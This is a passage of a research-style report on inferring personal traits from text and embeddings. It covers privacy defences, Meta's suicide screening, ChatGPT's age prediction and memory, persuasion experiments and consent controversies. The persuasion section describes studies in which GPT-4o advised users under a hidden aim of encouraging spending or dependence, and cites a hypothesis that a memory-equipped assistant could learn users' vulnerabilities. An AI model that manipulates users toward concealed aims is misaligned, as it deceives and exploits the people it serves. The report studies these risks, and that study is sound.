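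Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, propose Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what ChatGPT would store in its memory about a user after a given question, warns the user if this is sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" On about 36 questions, GPT-4o judged 94% to 100% of the rewordings less revealing than the originals, depending on the version of the tool. Two of the researchers found that 87% to 91% of the rewordings still led to useful answers.

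A rewrite can easily be less revealing than the original. Someone who asks how to quit cannabis probably uses it or is close to someone who does, and a predictor that works from topics would infer this from either version. The study also did not test the tool with users, so it is unknown whether people would accept its suggestions.

### Training the encoder to hide a trait

A company that computes embeddings can instead try to make the encoder discard a trait. In adversarial training, the encoder learns its normal task while a second model, the adversary, learns to predict the trait from the embeddings. Training adjusts the encoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

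task error − λ × adversary's error

The encoder therefore improves at the task and gets worse for the adversary, and λ sets how much the second aim counts.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested this on about 160,000 tweets per data set. They trained a small network as the encoder to tell whether a tweet was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. The traits were gender, age (under 35 or not) and race, which they approximated from dialect. Each group made up half of the data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

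During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, which looks like complete success. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker of the same design on the same tweets:

| Task and trait | New attacker, no defence | New attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
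| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The defence removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing for race in the sentiment task, but only about a fifth for gender and age. The adversary probably performed poorly during training because the embeddings kept changing as it learned, whereas the new attacker could train on a fixed encoder. Rare words also seem to have leaked information, since the encoder had few chances to adjust to them. For race in the sentiment task, the attacker's accuracy was 56.0% on the original tweets and 59.7% on tweets not used in training. Using five adversaries at once lowered the accuracy on the original tweets to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder no longer learned its task.

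The 57.3% accuracy on age is for a single tweet, and an attacker could do better by combining many tweets from the same person. A majority vote over 100 tweets would be right about 93% of the time if the errors were independent. Real errors are not independent, because someone who writes unlike their age group does so repeatedly, so the true figure would be lower.

In Plant and colleagues' study of shop reviews, adversarial training reduced the attacker's F1 for gender to 0.375, the score for always guessing the larger group, while F1 for predicting the review's star rating fell only from 0.714 to 0.705. Given the finding above, this result probably overstates the protection, because they trained the attacker alongside the defended model and did not train a new one afterwards.

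### Deleting directions from an embedding

Linear erasure edits the finished embeddings and leaves the encoder alone. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the labelled data contain two people aged 20 and two aged 40:

| Person | Age | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 20 | 3 | −3 |
| C | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 40 | 1 | −1 |

A linear predictor predicts every age correctly as 50 − 10 × the first number. Linear erasure sets that number to zero for everyone. The second number averages 0 in both age groups, so the best linear predictor then gives it no weight and predicts 30 for all four people.

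Real embeddings have hundreds of correlated numbers, so finding what to delete takes more work. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear predictor of the trait, deletes the direction of its weights, and repeats this on what is left until no new predictor beats guessing. LEACE, a later method, uses a single calculation to find the smallest change to the embeddings that leaves every number uncorrelated with the trait, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant answer on those data.

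The four people's ages can still be recovered from the table, however. The square of the second number is 9 for the 20-year-olds and 1 for the 40-year-olds, so 42.5 − 2.5 × the square gives every age exactly. A predictor that can compute squares, or a small neural network like Elazar and Goldberg's attacker, could find such a pattern. Linear erasure changes the embeddings little, because it removes only one direction for a trait such as age, and it would block most of the predictors that researchers use on embeddings today. An attacker can get around it by using a nonlinear predictor. It also needs labels for each trait it hides, and erasing age does little to hide neuroticism.

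### Noise and differential privacy

Random noise hides traits that nobody thought to label. Differential privacy is a way to state how much a given amount of noise hides. A randomised procedure M satisfies it with a privacy budget ε if, for any two inputs A and B that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(A) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(B) in S).

For a stored embedding, the record is the text itself, so A and B can be any two texts. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is 1.105, and an attacker who starts with even odds on whether the writer is a man or a woman can become at most 52.5% sure (1.105/2.105). The limit is 62% with ε = 0.5 and 99.3% with ε = 5.

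A common method adds noise from the Laplace distribution with a scale of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that replacing one input can change the output, summed over all its numbers. This works very well for averages. If a health service publishes the average depression score of 10,000 people on a scale from 0 to 27, changing one person moves the average by at most 0.0027, so ε = 0.1 needs noise with a scale of only 0.027.

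Differential privacy has to hide a single embedding with noise alone, because there is no other people's data to mask it. If each of 768 numbers lies between 0 and 1, two embeddings can differ by up to 768 in total, and ε = 0.5 calls for noise with a scale of about 1,500 on every number, which would leave nothing useful. Other kinds of noise can be smaller, but they are still many times the size of the numbers they protect.

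Plant and colleagues set Δ to 1 for embeddings whose numbers lie between 0 and 1. By the calculation above, their ε of 0.1 is really about 77, which guarantees almost nothing. The noise was still large, with a standard deviation of 14 on each number. In the English results, F1 for star ratings, averaged over encoders, fell from 0.714 to 0.600. The gender attacker's F1 on BERT embeddings fell to 0.375, no better than always guessing the larger group. At their next setting, ε = 0.5, it was back at 0.660, about what it scored without noise. This sudden recovery suggests that the attacker failed to learn from the noisiest embeddings, so an attacker trained for longer might do better there too.

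Another version tested replaces each word with one that has a similar embedding. It reduced performance on star-rating prediction less, with an F1 of 0.648. With RoBERTa, it cut the attacker's F1 for age from 0.773 to 0.501, close to the 0.449 from always guessing the largest group, but the F1 for gender was still 0.664, well above guessing.

Privacy budgets also add up across a person's messages. If an attacker can link 100 messages, each protected with ε = 0.5, the combined budget is 50. The bound on the probability ratio is then e^50, a 22-digit number, so the author has no meaningful guarantee even though the protection for each message is reasonable.

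### Why hiding a trait removes meaning

Better methods could narrow some of these gaps, but part of the conflict between privacy and usefulness is unavoidable. Suppose a service sorts messages by whether they are about homework, and half of them are. People under 20 write 80% of the homework messages and 20% of the others. Any embedding that identifies the topic perfectly also lets an attacker guess the writer's age group with 80% accuracy.

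If the embedding must contain nothing about age, the service has to label the same share q of messages as homework in both age groups. Among the under-20s, 80% of messages are about homework, so at least 0.8 − q of the labels are wrong. Among older writers, 20% of messages are about homework, so at least q − 0.2 of the labels are wrong. The average error across the two groups is therefore at least (0.8 − q + q − 0.2)/2, or 30%, for any q between 0.2 and 0.8, and it is higher outside that range. No encoder could get more than 70% of the topics right.

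Elazar and Goldberg found that hiding race made sentiment predictions less accurate on a set of tweets they had built so that sentiment and race were correlated. Without a defence, sentiment accuracy was 79.5%, and an attacker could predict race with 73.5% accuracy. Training the encoder against five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy to 58.6%, but sentiment accuracy fell to 71.5%.

Hiding age and gender removes an especially large amount of useful information from embeddings, because both affect so much of what people write about. The conflict between privacy and usefulness is greatest in mental health, where a service can depend on detecting the sensitive trait. A crisis line that sorts messages by urgency can try to hide its users' age, but it needs embeddings that contain information about distress.

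### Limiting access

Access controls leave the embeddings intact, so they cost little accuracy, but they protect only against people who lack access.

The strongest defence is to keep both text and embeddings on the user's device. This can work for searching one's own notes and for rewriting text to remove personal clues. Staab and colleagues found that every open model they tested beat Azure's masking, and that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 nearly matched GPT-4, so people with a powerful enough computer can rewrite their text without sending the original to anyone. A service that compares users with one another, such as a recommendation system, needs some data to leave the device.

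Encryption protects embeddings on stolen disks and backups. But most databases must decrypt embeddings to search them, so encryption doesn't stop the company, or an intruder who has taken over its systems, from reading them. Some methods can calculate distances on encrypted embeddings, but they are much slower. A faster option is to scramble all embeddings with a secret rotation that preserves the distances between them. This is risky because vec2vec, a method for translating embeddings from an unknown encoder, relies on such distances.

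Retention limits reduce the amount of writing available per person, but accuracy falls slowly as that amount shrinks. Ganesan and colleagues' predictors kept most of their accuracy on age and gender with only 20 messages per person. Retention limits must also cover the embeddings as well as the text. Deleting the link between an embedding and its author should help more, since an attacker then has only single messages to work with, but the service can no longer tailor its results to a user's history.

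Limits on queries and bulk downloads make some attacks harder. Vec2vec fails when it has too few embeddings to learn from, so a cap on exports could defeat it. But trait prediction needs only one person's embeddings and a few hundred labelled examples from the same encoder. If the posts are public, an attacker can download them and run an open encoder on them without the company's embeddings.

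## How inferred profiles are used and what harm follows

Companies already draw inferences about their users on a large scale, and the best-documented cases are safety features they have announced. Meta looks for signs of suicide risk, and OpenAI estimates which ChatGPT users are under 18. Commentators also worry about employers scoring applicants' personalities and chatbots exploiting users' weak points, but there is much less evidence that either happens. Hardly any documented use is known to make predictions from user embeddings, as the methods described so far do. Most either rely on what people wrote explicitly or combine text with account data, and companies rarely publish enough to show what kind of model they use.

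### Suicide screening at Meta

In November 2017, Facebook announced that it would use AI to find posts by people who might be suicidal. Facebook's *Under the hood* (2018) explains that keyword lists were not enough, because people also joke that their homework makes them want to kill themselves. Facebook trained a linear model to weigh short runs of words by how much more often they appeared in worrying posts than in harmless ones. A second model did the same for comments, since replies such as "Are you OK?" suggest that friends take a post seriously. Another classifier combined both scores with details such as the time of day and day of the week.

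Later versions added neural networks built on word vectors, which are embeddings of single words. No documented use comes closer to the embedding method. Text supplied about 80% of the information in the best version. The training labels were Facebook reviewers' decisions on posts that friends and relatives had reported. Facebook (2018) separately explained that the breakthrough was to use reported posts that turned out to be harmless as the negative examples, instead of ordinary posts. The model therefore had to learn a difficult distinction, but its labels were only readers' opinions, like the crowd workers' ratings of SuicideWatch users.

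The AI has always worked with human reviewers. According to Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017), it also determines which reports they see first. Reviewers can then send the person a list of support services or, in serious cases, ask the emergency services to check on them. AFP's *Facebook trains artificial intelligence to spot suicidal signs* (2017) reported that privacy rules kept the system out of some places.

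Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) reports that the company made over 19,000 referrals to emergency services in the previous year. Meta does not say how many of those people were in danger, how many flagged posts its reviewers dismissed, or what happened after the visits. The company has more than three billion users, so it made about six referrals per million. Unnecessary police visits are therefore rare across the platform, although they could still make up a large share of the referrals. If users died by suicide at the worldwide rate, about 270,000 would die that way in a year, so the referrals could have reached at most 7% of them.

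The screening also exposes less than it may seem to, because it classifies posts rather than people. Someone who writes about suicide on Facebook has usually already told their friends, while someone who writes about it to a chatbot may have told nobody else.

In July 2026 Meta began alerting parents who supervise their teenager's Instagram account if the teenager's chats with its AI suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. In February, *As Meta battles addiction claims in court* (Ortutay, 2026) had reported similar alerts for searches. According to Meta's *Suicide prevention*, the search alerts require repeated attempts within a short time, whereas one chat can be enough for the new ones. A person reviews every flagged chat, and Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's meaning is ambiguous, accepting that some alerts will be unnecessary. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency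 services about chats by adults and teenagers.

Sending ambiguous cases to parents is reasonable if a false alarm typically leads to an awkward conversation. But the policy does not address teenagers whose parents are the reason for their distress, for whom a correct alert could be worse than a false one. Meta consulted more than 75 clinicians about the chatbot's replies, not about alerting parents, and it has published no figures on what happens after an alert.

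Crisis Text Line uses predictions to decide whom to answer first, so errors do much less harm. The charity's *Detecting Crisis* reports that its model identifies 86% of people at severe imminent risk in their first conversation, which helps counsellors answer 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. *Detecting Crisis* gives no false alarm rate, but a false alarm only moves someone up the queue and makes others wait a little longer. Someone the model misses still reaches a counsellor.

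### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* traces the plan to lawsuits and news stories about teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as account age, the times of day the account is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. The current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds general topics of conversation. Text is therefore one of several inputs, and OpenAI does not say how the model processes it.

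An age estimate can override the date of birth a user gave. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved accounts that it estimates belong to under-18s into a separate version of ChatGPT (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). This version restricts graphic violence and sexual or romantic role-play, among other things, and steers homework questions towards step-by-step help. OpenAI's head of youth said the chatbot also shouldn't call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings (quoted in Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

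OpenAI's descriptions of the system give no error rates. The only public figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would leave about 12 million without the protections. This error would have mattered even more for OpenAI's planned "Adult Mode", which was to allow erotic chats, but the company postponed it indefinitely in March 2026.

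There is no figure for the opposite error. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults, including paying subscribers, who ended up in teen mode, but complaints don't show how common the problem is. Reducing one error increases the other. Suppose a system's age estimates miss by a typical 5 years in either direction, about as good as the best text-based estimates for Facebook users. To catch 88% of 17-year-olds, it has to treat everyone with an estimated age below about 23 as a minor. These are the chances that it places a person in teen mode:

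| True age | Chance of teen mode |
|---|---|
| 17 | 88% |
| 20 | 72% |
| 25 | 34% |
| 30 | 8% |
| 40 | 0.03% |

OpenAI's system also uses the stated date of birth and other signals, so it should be more accurate than this. But any system that flags most 17-year-olds from noisy estimates will also flag many students and young workers. OpenAI says it applies the teen settings when it is unsure of a user's age, which places even more adults under those settings.

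Adults in teen mode can keep using ChatGPT with restrictions or prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a government ID. Users in Italy may need both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. In January OpenAI promised that misjudged users would always have a fast and simple way to confirm their age. According to its help page, verification is now not available to every account, but adults moved into teen mode by an updated prediction can verify at any time. A wrong guess from weak evidence thus pushes people to hand over much stronger evidence, such as a photograph of their face. OpenAI has called its approach "a privacy compromise for adults" and considers it worthwhile.

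OpenAI has a reasonable case for predicting users' ages. Checking everyone's ID would expose far more people's personal data, and leaving teenagers without protection would also cause harm. With prediction, only people whose age is misjudged are asked for documents. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how many people are misjudged, which only OpenAI knows.

### What ChatGPT remembers

ChatGPT's memory is a set of notes that the chatbot writes about a user and uses in later conversations. Unlike an embedding, a note is a plain sentence, so anyone with access to the account can read it. Dash and colleagues studied 2,050 such notes from the chat histories of 80 volunteers, most of them in the United States and western Europe. ChatGPT had written 96% of the notes without being asked.

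That figure could be slightly too high, because the researchers searched for English words such as "remember" and "store", and some volunteers probably wrote in German, Italian, French or Spanish. But in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, a Rutgers University audit, Zaman and Hoque (2026) searched for requests in four languages, allowed for typing errors, and got nearly the same result. Users had asked for fewer than 5% of 7,051 notes. The data came from the same 1,057 volunteers whose ChatGPT histories Zaman and Garimella had studied.

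Dash and colleagues classed 52% of the notes as containing psychological information, though most of it was less intimate than that term suggests. Nearly three quarters of those notes included a wish, preference or goal. Others were more personal, such as a note that the user felt lonely despite having friends and family. About 28% of all notes contained personal data in the legal sense, and 7% contained special-category data, mostly about health. GPT-4o classified the notes, and it agreed with the researchers on only 74% of a checked sample for the legal categories, so the 28% and 7% figures are approximate. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the volunteers, although OpenAI's policy is not to store sensitive details unless users ask.

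Few of the notes were guesses. GPT-4o classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing what the user had said, 14% as following logically from it, and 9% as having weak or no support. A typical weakly supported note was "User likes Nirvana" after someone asked for similar bands. Some unsupported notes probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o was not given. So memory mostly harms people by recording true things they mentioned in passing, and this harm hardly depends on how accurately traits can be predicted.

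Zaman and Hoque report that 41% of the notes in their audit disclosed health information, but their risk scores suggest a lower figure. Llama-3.3-70B labelled 2,899 notes as health disclosures but scored only 1,291 notes above "no risk", the score for text without personal health data. By the model's own scoring, more than half of the 2,899 therefore contained no such data. Most of them mentioned only a person's age, gender or occupation, and excluding those notes lowers the share to 16%.

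The paper's most striking claim is that chatbot memory turns passing symptoms into lasting traits. For example, a user asks about a cough once, and a note then describes a persistent cough as if it were part of who they are. This does happen, and it is a problem because a chatbot might still treat someone as ill months after they recovered. But the evidence that it is common is weak. The paper's examples are real notes that a language model reworded to protect the users. Symptoms made up 16% of health disclosures in the conversations but only 4% (125 notes) of those in memory. Memory seems to filter out most symptoms, and it stores the rest without dates.

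Both studies describe ChatGPT's older memory system. Zaman and Hoque write that by September 2026 the default was a "Memory Summary", which does not show individual notes, and that exported data no longer seemed to include those notes. Users can switch back to the old system, but researchers can no longer repeat these audits using donated histories.

### Advertising, hiring and insurance

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the content and advertisements they see, starting that December. Somebody who talks about hiking might see advertisements for boots. The company said it would not use conversations about topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation in this way. ChatGPT also carries advertisements, but not on accounts that OpenAI believes belong to minors. This gives OpenAI a financial reason to classify uncertain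 users as adults, although its stated rule is to treat them as minors.

Matching an advertisement to the topic of a conversation doesn't require estimating anyone's traits. Neither company has said that it infers personality for advertising, and a stated interest in hiking boots is probably more useful to a shoe company than an extraversion score.

The clearest case in insurance is Admiral, a British car insurer. The Guardian reported in November 2016 that the company would offer discounts to young drivers whose Facebook posts suggested a careful personality. Short, concrete sentences and lists would count in a driver's favour, and heavy use of exclamation marks would count against. Facebook refused to allow this just before the launch, so the product did not launch as planned. Although Admiral planned only discounts, drivers who did not qualify would have paid more than those who did.

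The model trained on millions of job-interview transcripts shows that hiring firms have the means to infer personality. It is unknown how often employers reject people because of such scores, since applicants rarely see them and employers have little reason to publish them.

Chats can also change owners. Character.AI, which lets people talk with invented characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. TechSpot reported in November that 42 state attorneys general had moved to block a sale of Character.AI users' chats. In early December, Character.AI said a buyer had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. The buyer will receive user data, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

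That exception depends on Character.AI knowing who is under 18. If its age checks missed 12% of minors, the rate reported for ChatGPT, the buyer would receive about one in eight minors' accounts along with the adults'. The buyer would also receive the text of the chats, so it could prompt a chat model to infer any trait without embeddings or labelled data. Companion chats are probably more like the probing conversations in which GPT-4 inferred personality fairly well than like requests for help with spreadsheets. There is no evidence that the buyer plans to infer traits from the chats.

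In January 2022 Politico reported that the charity Crisis Text Line had shared anonymised conversations with Loris, a for-profit company it had founded to make customer-service software. The purpose was to teach companies to talk politely to customers, not to profile anyone, but people texting in a crisis were unlikely to expect their messages to be used this way. The charity ended the arrangement within days.

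### Whether personal traits make messages more persuasive

The fear of personality profiling rests largely on the idea that a message works better when it fits the reader's character. The best-known evidence comes from Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) used page likes to target people high or low in extraversion or openness. Advertisements that matched the trait got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or general ones.

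A 50% gain in purchases can still be small in absolute terms. One of the campaigns reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) also pointed out, in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, that Facebook's software chose which people in each audience saw which advertisement. The groups may have differed in more than whether the advertisement matched their profile, and those other differences could explain some of the gain.

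Chat models make it easy to write a different version of a message for each type of reader. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues gave 1,788 people messages that ChatGPT had tailored to traits such as personality, political ideology or moral values. Tailored messages had significantly more influence, though most measures were people's own ratings of how persuasive a message was.

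Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education and a few similar facts. GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of moving the participant towards its side, though the plausible range is wide, from 26% to 161%. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. GPT-4 without the facts was not clearly more persuasive than people, but these comparisons with human debaters don't by themselves show how much the facts added.

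Larger experiments that isolate the effect of personal data on persuasion have found little or no benefit. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 the demographic and political details of some of their 8,587 participants. Tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and general ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) then tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Personalisation added less than one percentage point of opinion change on average. Training models specifically to persuade increased their persuasive effect by as much as 51%, and a better prompt increased it by as much as 27%.

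In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits help predict who will change their mind. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as encouraging spending or dependence. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four models predicted each person's new rating from the transcript, with or without their demographics and Big Five scores.

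| Model | Correlation without the profile | Correlation with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Only DeepSeek showed a meaningful gain. The conversation's content predicted the change in belief moderately well, and knowing the person's traits added almost nothing. This tests prediction, so it doesn't rule out that a chatbot could use a profile to choose better arguments. Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which giving a chatbot only a hidden aim was nearly as effective as giving it explicit psychological tactics. The chatbot's aim therefore seems more dangerous than its knowledge of the user.

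The experiments are more consistent than their headline findings suggest. Tailoring seems to help a little, more reliably for products than for politics, and a persuasive general message is hard to improve on. Most of these studies used self-reported rather than inferred traits. If a message gains in proportion to how well it fits the reader, tailoring to estimates that correlate at 0.3 with the true trait keeps only about 30% of the benefit, so a gain of one percentage point would shrink to about 0.3.

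Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that an assistant with memory could learn over many sessions which explanations a user accepts and where that person is vulnerable. They present this as a hypothesis to investigate, and nobody has tested it yet. Most of the experiments above last a single session, so they can't show whether it is true.

The Cambridge Analytica case made many people afraid of personality profiling. In 2014 the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan collected data through a Facebook quiz app, which also gathered information about users' friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people could have been affected. Kogan predicted personality from the data, mainly from page likes and not from text, and passed the results to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

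There is good reason to doubt that this changed many votes. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, concluded in 2020 that the company had mostly used well-known methods and had probably exaggerated how much data it held. Kogan told colleagues in 2018 that his predictions were six times as likely to get all five of a person's traits wrong as to get all five right. He had an interest in saying so, but the figure is plausible. If the errors on the five traits were independent, it would mean getting each trait right about 41% of the time, close to the 40.5% of people that a correlation of 0.25 places in the correct third. Tens of millions of people were indisputably harmed by losing control of their data, whether or not the predictions worked.

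### Correct inferences expose and wrong ones mislabel

A correct inference can harm someone by revealing private information, such as a pregnancy or depression, to people they had not chosen to tell. People are also harmed when an inference is wrong and they are treated as someone they are not. More accurate models make fewer of these errors but reveal more private information, so improving accuracy does not make profiling safe in general.

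How accurate a model must be to do damage depends mostly on whom its mistakes hurt. Suppose a shop has one advertisement for extraverts and one for introverts, and a matching advertisement sells 1.5 times as many items as a mismatched one. If the shop shows them at random, half of people get the right one. Using estimates that have a correlation of 0.3 with actual extraversion raises that to 60% and increases sales by about 4% over random display. Knowing everyone's personality would increase sales by 20%. A 4% increase can be worthwhile for a large campaign, and a customer who sees the wrong advertisement loses almost nothing. The shop can also advertise only to the tenth of people with the highest estimates, about 71% of whom are above the median in extraversion.

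Suppose an employer, which might hope for the same kind of profit, rejects every applicant whose estimated conscientiousness is below the median. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.25 with actual conscientiousness, the employer would turn away 42% of the applicants who are more conscientious than the median. The estimates would also barely predict job performance. If conscientiousness correlates with performance at 0.2, roughly what reviews of many studies report, and the estimates are related to performance only through conscientiousness, they correlate with performance at 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Estimates with that correlation would place an applicant on the correct side of the median for job performance 52% of the time.

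A company with a hundred thousand applicants might still gain slightly on average and never notice the good people it rejected, though each of them would feel the loss.

Exposure hurts most when the inferred fact is specific and somebody would act on it. Learning that someone is probably a bit more extraverted than average reveals almost nothing. When the fact is one that somebody would act on, even a poor model can do harm if its operator doesn't mind mistakes. For example, a police force that persecutes gay people could use a list on which most names are wrong. Such a list would harm both the gay people it exposes and the people it wrongly names.

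The table compares the uses on these terms.

| Use | If the inference is right | If it is wrong | What is known about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising by personality | The person sees a slightly more persuasive message | The person sees an irrelevant message | Raw correlations of about 0.25 to 0.35 from posts |
| Teen mode in ChatGPT | A minor gets protections without an ID check | An adult loses features or hands over a selfie or ID | 12% of minors missed at times, with no figure for adults |
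| Alerts to parents or emergency services | Help may arrive, or a private crisis may reach the wrong person | Frightened parents or an unnecessary police visit | No published rate |
| Chatbot memory | Private facts stay readable in the account | Advice rests on an outdated or mistaken note | About 9% of notes had weak or no support |
| Personality scores in hiring | The employer learns a trait the applicant did not mean to show | A suitable applicant loses a job | A correlation of 0.37 from job interviews |

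Alerts about suicide risk are the hardest case, because a false alarm, an alert to the wrong person and a failure to act can all do severe harm. False alarms outnumber true ones in any general population, which is the strongest reason to have a person check each case, as Meta does. Human review helps much less with deciding whom to alert, because a reviewer can see that a message is serious but usually can't tell whether a teenager's father is the right person to call.

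The harm also depends on whether people can find out what a system has inferred about them. ChatGPT shows users the age category it has assigned them in the account settings, and at least some adults can get it changed. Its older memory feature let users read and delete individual notes, which is harder under the new default. Someone who gets the wrong advertisement can ignore it without knowing why it appeared, but a job applicant with a low personality score may be told only that the company chose somebody else.

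## Consent and data-protection law

People can consent to an inference only if they know about it, but the researchers, charities and companies that infer traits have usually asked permission only to use the posts, if they asked at all. Lawmakers wrote most privacy rules for information that people hand over, so the rules are hard to apply to traits that software infers afterwards.

### The Facebook volunteers

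Ganesan and colleagues' results for age, gender and personality come from the myPersonality data, as does much of the other evidence in this field. According to *myPersonality Project website* (Stillwell and Kosinski, 2015), David Stillwell built the myPersonality app in 2007, just after his undergraduate psychology course, and planned to send its personality questionnaire to 50 friends. Friends of friends passed it on, and about six million people had taken a questionnaire by the time he closed the app in 2012. Their only reward, according to the University of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre, was feedback on their results.

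About 40% also agreed to donate data from their Facebook profiles. They had to accept a consent statement and then confirm in a Facebook pop-up, and the app recorded nothing about their friends. This was careful by the standards of the time. Graham Cluley's *Four-million Facebook users' data wide open for anyone to download for years* quotes the promise made to them that the information "cannot be traced back to the individual user".

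Stillwell and Kosinski removed names from the data and shared samples with other academics for non-commercial research. More than 280 people from nearly 150 institutions registered for access, including researchers at Facebook and Google, according to SC Magazine's report on a May 2018 *New Scientist* investigation. One professor put login details in a file for students on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, which left the data accessible for four years to anyone who found the file. Digital Trends reported that the exposed data included the status updates of 150,000 people. Removing the name from a status update does little to protect someone whose update mentions a school, a sister and a birthday.

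Stillwell and Kosinski closed the professor's account and describe the leak as the only one in nine years. They had stopped sharing the data in April 2018 because vetting projects and complying with regulations had become too much work for two people. In August, Archibong (2018) announced in *An Update on Our App Investigation* that Facebook had banned the app for refusing an audit and for sharing information with researchers and companies under weak protections, and that it would notify about four million people. Fortune (2018) reported that Stillwell called the ban "nonsensical" because nobody had used the app since 2012. He also told reporters that Facebook had long known about the research. In 2011, it had invited him to a workshop on using its data.

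The two sides also disagree about data sharing with companies. Stillwell and Kosinski say they never shared data for any commercial purpose, which could be true even if company researchers had access for academic projects.

Aleksandr Kogan's *Written evidence* to a British parliamentary committee points to another gap in the consent. Kogan, who later supplied data to Cambridge Analytica, introduced Stillwell to a man who wanted the myPersonality data for SCL, Cambridge Analytica's parent firm. Stillwell considered it for a few months and refused, because he had told his users that the data was for academic work. According to Kogan, he, Stillwell and Kosinski then proposed to sell SCL personality predictions instead, using a model that Stillwell and Kosinski had already developed. Stillwell and Kosinski say that SCL never had their data, algorithms or expertise. Whatever became of the proposal,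 keeping a promise about data doesn't settle what happens to a model trained on it, and the model can score millions of people who never saw the quiz.

Consent was also difficult to withdraw. Ganesan and colleagues published in 2021 and Peters and Matz in 2023, years after the sharing stopped, so copies were still in use. Peters and Matz ran the posts through GPT-4, which runs on company servers. The volunteers had agreed to academic research, and this was academic research, but nobody filling in a quiz in 2010 could have foreseen it. Volunteers also had no obvious institution to complain to. The University of Cambridge told Varsity that it neither owned nor controlled the app or its data.

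### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans Radar monitored people's tweets without their consent. Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, launched the app on 29 October 2014 and suspended it nine days later. Anyone could sign up, and the app then searched the tweets of everybody they followed for a list of words and phrases that might indicate distress. When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support, without notifying the tweet's writer.

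People with mental-health problems objected that Samaritans' Radar app would force them to censor themselves in a place where they found support. A petition quoted in BBC News' *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* warned that stalkers and bullies would learn when their targets were most vulnerable. Samaritans argued that all the data was public, so privacy was not an issue.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, rejected Samaritans' position in a letter that Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) published in full. It reasoned that the app processed personal data because it singled out individuals and stored their Twitter IDs with a count of how often it had flagged them. Samaritans was legally responsible even though an agency had built the software, since the charity had decided its purpose. Given that purpose, some of the data was very likely about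 health. An organisation that collects public information must still treat people fairly, and an email from Samaritans carries far more weight than a tweet, especially if the person who wrote the tweet was never in distress.

The regulator also treated accuracy as part of fairness. Press reports suggested that only 4% of alerts were genuine, and officials doubted that a system with such a low success rate could be fair. The press figure deserves little weight by itself, but it is plausible for an imperfect test of a rare condition. Samaritans had relied on a study linking the rate of worrying tweets to suicide rates, but a link across whole populations doesn't show that the writer of a particular tweet is in danger.

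The officials concluded that the app was "unlikely to be compliant" with the Data Protection Act. They gave this opinion in a letter, without a court ruling, and noted that nobody had complained of actual damage. Samaritans deleted the data and closed the app permanently in March 2015.

### Contextual integrity

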